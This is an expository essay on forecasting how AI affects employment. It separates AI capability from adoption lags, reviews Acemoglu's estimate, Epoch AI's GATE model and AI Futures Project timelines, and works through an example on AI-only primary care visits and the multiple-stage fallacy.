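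Not all forecasts of displacement are too high. The famous misses come from a few prominent people, such as Hinton. Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years can't be judged yet, though Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* considers it unlikely. Ordinary forecasters expected little effect on jobs by now and were right. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect full automation of labour until 2116. Part of this 69-year gap comes from how the questions were worded. But AI researchers, who are among the people most likely to overrate AI's abilities, apparently expected a very long delay before its full effect on jobs.

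Forecasters should raise their estimates of what AI will be able to do, and treat how quickly that leads to job losses as a separate and much less certain question. Todd's review supports higher forecasts of capability, but it doesn't support predictions of large job losses. The record of MOOCs is compatible with the review because it concerns disruption rather than capability. A forecaster who used that record to discount every claim about AI would have been badly wrong about capability.

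The small effects on jobs so far are also weak evidence about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor expected them because institutions change slowly, and Patel expected them because AI can't yet learn on the job. Since both explanations predicted small effects, observing them gives no reason to prefer either. But the explanations imply very different things about the 2030s. If Patel is right, AI could displace workers quickly once it can learn on the job, and a forecast extrapolated from the earlier years would miss this.

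Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, but that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence from today's systems can settle the matter, because the dispute is about far more capable systems.

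Software development probably offers the best early evidence, because AI is strongest there, programmers need no licence, and, as Patel points out, the code records much of what a new employee would have to learn. If AI comes to do nearly all of a programmer's current tasks and employment still holds up, limits on AI's capability can't be what protects those jobs, and forecasters should expect slow displacement in other occupations too. If programming jobs instead fall sharply within a few years of that point, Patel's explanation becomes much more likely, and employment in other unlicensed office work may hold up only until AI is as good at that work as it is at programming.

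## Building lags, bottlenecks and frictions into AI impact forecasts

Forecasters have to estimate how long AI's impact will be delayed, even if they can't yet tell whether missing abilities or slow institutions are holding AI back. Published forecasts do this in very different ways, which is one reason they disagree so much. *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, contrasts economists who expect AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years with people who think it could push world growth above 30% a year.

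### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It is the product of three numbers:

share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving

≈ 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% in ten years. The estimate accounts for delay only by assuming that firms would automate 23% of exposed tasks in that time. He took that share from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of a vision system with the wages of the people who now do the same visual tasks. The estimate therefore uses a cost comparison for one kind of AI to represent every source of delay in the economy, including licensing and payment rules. The formula also has no adoption rate, so it can't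 show whether firms would automate the other 77% of exposed tasks in year eleven or never.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* follows the same method but puts the exposed share of labour income at 40%, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. Combining that share with his other two numbers would give a gain of about 1.3%. If all the tasks Acemoglu counts as exposed were profitable to automate, the gain would still be only 2.9%, so delay explains little of the gap between his estimate and forecasts of explosive growth. An online critique, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones, such as faster scientific research.

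### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE is a simulation of the world economy, which Epoch AI describes in *GATE* (2025). Spending on AI buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more spending. Users can change the settings, and five of them govern delays and bottlenecks:

| Setting | Default | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute adjustment timescale | 2 years | 1 to 4 | How fast money becomes working AI chips |
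| Capital adjustment timescale | 1 year | 0.5 to 2 | How fast money becomes other equipment and buildings |
| FLOP gap | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | How early AI starts to automate more tasks |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | How much the remaining human tasks hold back output |
| Movement of workers | Perfect | Perfect or none | Whether displaced workers move to other tasks |

The two-year figure for chips has the best evidence. A study of 635 chip factories started between 1990 and 2020 found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years to begin production, depending on the region.

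The FLOP gap is much more speculative, and Epoch AI admits that it has only weak evidence for this setting. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. GATE starts with a largest run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and assumes that a run of about 10³⁶·⁵, nearly eleven factors of ten more, would produce AI that can do every task. With a gap of 0.55, AI can do 20% of tasks only after the first 45% of that distance, or almost five factors of ten. At the recent pace, growth in computing power alone would take about a decade to cover that, though better algorithms would shorten the time.

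The substitution parameter represents bottlenecks. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity and people go on doing the rest as before. In GATE the economy's effective labour then grows by a factor of

(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −1 this is 1/(1 − f), the limit Amdahl's law sets on the speedup of a job when a fraction f of it becomes instant. If AI takes over half of all tasks, the default of −0.65 gives 2.9 times as much effective labour. The two ends of the range give 1.15 times and 32 times, so the forecast depends heavily on ρ. The default comes from estimates of how easily the whole economy replaces labour with capital, but ρ measures how easily one task makes up for another.

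GATE has no setting for regulation, though Epoch AI suggests that later versions might include rules that protect certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges. Epoch AI also acknowledges in its documentation that neither option for how workers move is realistic. With the default settings, about 20% of the world's output, nearly $20 trillion a year, goes into AI development immediately, according to *Announcing GATE*. Actual spending on AI chips and data centres when the simulation starts is about $200 billion a year. Epoch AI therefore advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

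*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) models institutional frictions by adding terms for lock-in to old technology and for the burden of checking new knowledge. But it simulates many possible values for these terms, and a forecaster needs to know which values are right.

### Forecasts of when AI will be capable

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, from which Epoch AI took several of GATE's settings, is mainly about the gap between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's central estimate was that the second needs roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as the first, and that developers would cross the gap in about three years. Davidson counted an AI as able to do a task if organisations could profitably put it to work within a year of making that a priority, so the definition allows at most a year for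 adoption. Davidson's later, simpler model gives about a year to superintelligence, provided that AI can keep accelerating its own software research without more chips, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

That update is the November forecast of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), the group had described a simple way to predict when AI could take over programming at the leading AI company. It uses three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's estimates were:

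- AI currently makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast.
- The gain over unaided work, now 1, doubles every 5 months.
- Full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, or a gain of 19.

The gain has to double log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 times, which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Under even their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They now all expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

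These are dates for capability, and the August forecasts explicitly assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. The models have no parameter for a hospital's security review or an insurer's payment rules. Reading the 35–65% as the chance that AI will have taken over white-collar work by 2028 means assuming no adoption lag.

The capability dates are uncertain too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. By November they estimated that the speed-up from AI was about five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but a forecaster who had settled on a pace in February would have been badly out of date by the end of the year.

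Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points to a missing delay between AI that automates AI research, which METR's evidence concerns, and AI that beats experts in every field. Getting from one to the other may require data from those fields, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but doesn't estimate how long it would last. The objection is a good one because the survey of scientists who used AI found that their bottleneck had often moved to experiments and data collection.

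Surveys of experts leave the delay implicit, as the gap between two forecasts. AI researchers have been asked when machines will outperform people at every task and when all labour will be automated. By the figures Sarma and colleagues give, the gap between their answers fell from 104 years in one survey to 69 in another a year later. Few researchers can have learned that much in a year about how institutions adopt technology, so the gap is probably a by-product of how people answer two loosely related questions. Different wordings of the same question can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

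The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and some of its questions are closer to what a forecaster of jobs needs. In the first round, in 2025, the median expert expected people to use generative AI in about 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that growth has a slope of a little under 0.3 a year, compared with 0.44 for online school courses from 2000 to 2007. The forecast is easy to score, but it combines every lag, bottleneck and friction in one number, so if it misses, it will be hard to tell which of them the experts misjudged.

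### AI visits in primary care in 2031

None of these forecasts includes a separate estimate of the chance that law and payment rules will allow a use of AI. For a regulated occupation, that may be the most important number, as a worked example shows. The example is a forecast of the share of American primary care visits in 2031 that clinicians would otherwise have held but that AI handles alone, with no clinician seeing the patient or approving the decision. That share is now close to zero, and even Utah's pilots run under a doctor's licence.

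All four inputs are illustrative. The evidence from telemedicine gives only a rough idea of what is reasonable.

| Input | Value | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that AI could handle alone | 60% | Medicare's telehealth list covers 88% of spending on primary care doctors, but AI would have no clinician to judge what it misses |
| Chance that law and payment permit it | 50% | None; a judgement |
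| Suitable visits for which patients use AI, where permitted | 30% | Telehealth's share is about 28% in mental health and 6% in primary care |
| AI visits that replace a clinician's visit | 50% | Estimates for telehealth range from 12% to 85% |

If law and payment permit it, the share is

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09

or 9%. Multiplying by the 50% chance of permission gives a mean of 4.5%.

The wording of the question matters a good deal, because AI's share of visits can be much larger than the share clinicians lose. With these inputs, AI would hold 18 consultations for every 100 visits that take place today. Half of those would be visits that would not otherwise have happened, so the total would rise to 109 and AI's share would be 16.5%. A company could truthfully announce that figure while clinicians lost only 9% of their visits.

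Now suppose that AI improves faster than expected. It can handle 80% of visits, law and payment permit it, patients use it for 70% of the suitable visits, and 80% of those replace a clinician's visit. The share is then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

or 45%, ten times the mean. None of these inputs is absurd by itself. They also tend to go together, because an AI good enough for 80% of visits would probably win over more patients and leave fewer of them needing a second appointment with a doctor.

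### Two parts instead of one number

The mean of 4.5% is a poor forecast because it is an unlikely outcome. If regulators and insurers don't permit AI to work alone, the share will be close to zero. If they do, the central estimate is 9%, and the share could be several times higher.

The forecaster should therefore state two things: the probability p that law and payment permit the service, and a distribution for the share if they do. If F(x) is the chance that the share is at most x given permission, and the share is zero otherwise, then the overall chance is

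(1 − p) + p × F(x)

Different evidence should change each part of the forecast. A new Medicare rule should change p and barely affect F, while a large trial of AI diagnosis should mostly change F. A forecaster who publishes only the 4.5% can't show which part was wrong once the outcome is known. A medical school deciding how many family doctors to train also needs to know that there is some chance of a very large change, which the mean doesn't show.

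Some states could permit the service while others ban it, which would produce outcomes between the two parts. Even if no state permits it, informal use of chatbots could replace some appointments.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying many cautious estimates can push a forecast far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A standard example comes from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave

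0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

or about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. Getting through one stage was evidence that Trump could get through the next. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the answer would have been 16%.

The number of stages is also partly up to the forecaster. In the worked example, a single 50% probability covers both law and payment. Someone could split it into state law, federal approval of the software, insurance payment and malpractice cover, and give each a plausible 60%. The combined probability would then fall from 50% to 13%, although nothing about the world has changed. People rarely assign 95% to a step they can imagine failing, so adding stages usually lowers the forecast.

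People can also get around obstacles. A company that can't get insurers to pay can charge patients directly. A doctor could sign off on thousands of AI consultations without reading most of them, which wouldn't count as AI working alone but would have nearly the same effect on jobs. Several obstacles can also be removed at once, as when telemedicine's payment and privacy rules were relaxed in March 2020.

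Correlation alone can change the worked forecast a great deal, even if every input keeps the same average. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes very strong by 2031 and an 80% chance that it improves more modestly:

| | Strong AI | Modest AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 20% | 80% | |
| Visits that AI could handle alone | 80% | 55% | 60% |
| Chance of permission | 80% | 42.5% | 50% |
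| Uptake where permitted | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Replaces a clinician's visit | 80% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Share if permitted | 44.8% | 4.7% | |

The averages match the original inputs, but the mean is now

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.448 + 0.8 × 0.425 × 0.047 ≈ 0.088

or 8.8%, almost twice the 4.5%. There is a 50% chance of almost nothing, a 34% chance of about 5% and a 16% chance of about 45%.

The correlation could also run the other way if stronger AI prompts stricter rules, as it may have done in therapy. If the chance of permission were 20% with strong AI and 57.5% with modest AI, the average chance would still be 50%, but the mean would fall to 3.9%. The multiple-stage fallacy is a good reason to model how the steps depend on each other, but not to raise every forecast made by multiplication, because a service that needs a licence, a payer and willing patients is less likely than one that needs only willing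 patients.

### Guarding against it

Each probability should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For uptake, forecasters should estimate how many patients would choose an AI that doctors trust, regulators allow and insurers pay for. If they instead base the estimate on patients' reactions to today's chatbots, they will count the same doubts about quality several times.

Steps that depend on the same cause belong in the same scenario. Three or four scenarios, each with a consistent set of inputs, are easier to check than a long chain of averages. The list of obstacles also needs a matching list of ways round them. If three independent routes to permission have chances of 30%, 20% and 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds is

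1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.55

even though each route is unlikely by itself.

The last check compares the product with a direct estimate from similar cases. Telemedicine accounted for about 6% of primary care visits once insurers paid for it and clinics had the equipment. A forecaster who predicts 0.1% for AI where law and payment permit it would need a strong reason to think patients would like it much less than telemedicine, while one who predicts 45% would need to explain what AI offers that a video appointment doesn't, such as an immediate answer at midnight for a few cents.

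Todd reviewed forecasts of AI's abilities that proved too low, so the first input in the example should have the widest range and be revised most often. Those underestimates are no reason to raise the input for uptake, since telemedicine forecasters mostly overestimated uptake.

### What to forecast separately and what to watch

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy, and plans that change when an observable indicator passes a set level. Their examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both measure capability. Forecasters of jobs also need indicators for the steps between capability and displacement, and for primary care they might be:

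| Forecast separately | Indicator to watch | Less useful figure |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do alone | Serious mistakes per thousand ordinary patients, over many thousands of cases | Scores on medical exams |
| Bottlenecks | Share of AI consultations that end with a referral for an examination or test | Number of tasks AI can do |
| Checking | Clinicians' minutes per AI consultation | Time that users say they save |
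| Law | Share of Americans living where AI may treat patients without a clinician's approval | Number of pilots announced |
| Payment | Whether Medicare and large private insurers pay for a visit with no clinician | Investment in AI health companies |
| Liability | Whether malpractice insurers cover AI that works alone, and at what price | Companies' promises to accept responsibility |
| Uptake | AI's share of all primary care consultations | Share of people who have ever used AI |
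| Substitution | Clinicians' visits per person in states that permit AI, compared with similar states that don't | Number of AI consultations |
| Jobs | New hires, hours and pay of primary care clinicians | Total number of doctors |

User figures are the easiest to find and to misread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% and describes it as faster than adoption of the personal computer or the internet. That figure counts users, but the uptake forecast needs a share of consultations.

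The indicators probably won't change in the order the table lists them. Regulators may wait for safety data that companies can't collect until regulators let them treat patients, so the first sign of change may be a state that stops requiring a doctor to approve each decision. A forecaster can decide in advance how to revise the forecast. If by the end of 2028 no large state has permitted AI to treat patients alone and Medicare has no way of paying for it, p for 2031 should fall well below 50%, because Medicare's restrictions on telemedicine lasted nearly 20 years. If a large state permits it but patients use it for only 5% of suitable visits, p should rise and the estimate of uptake should fall.

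Effects on the number of doctors would appear last, because the number of training places largely determines how many doctors there are. Shorter waits for appointments, fewer advertised posts for family doctors and slower growth in their pay would come sooner.
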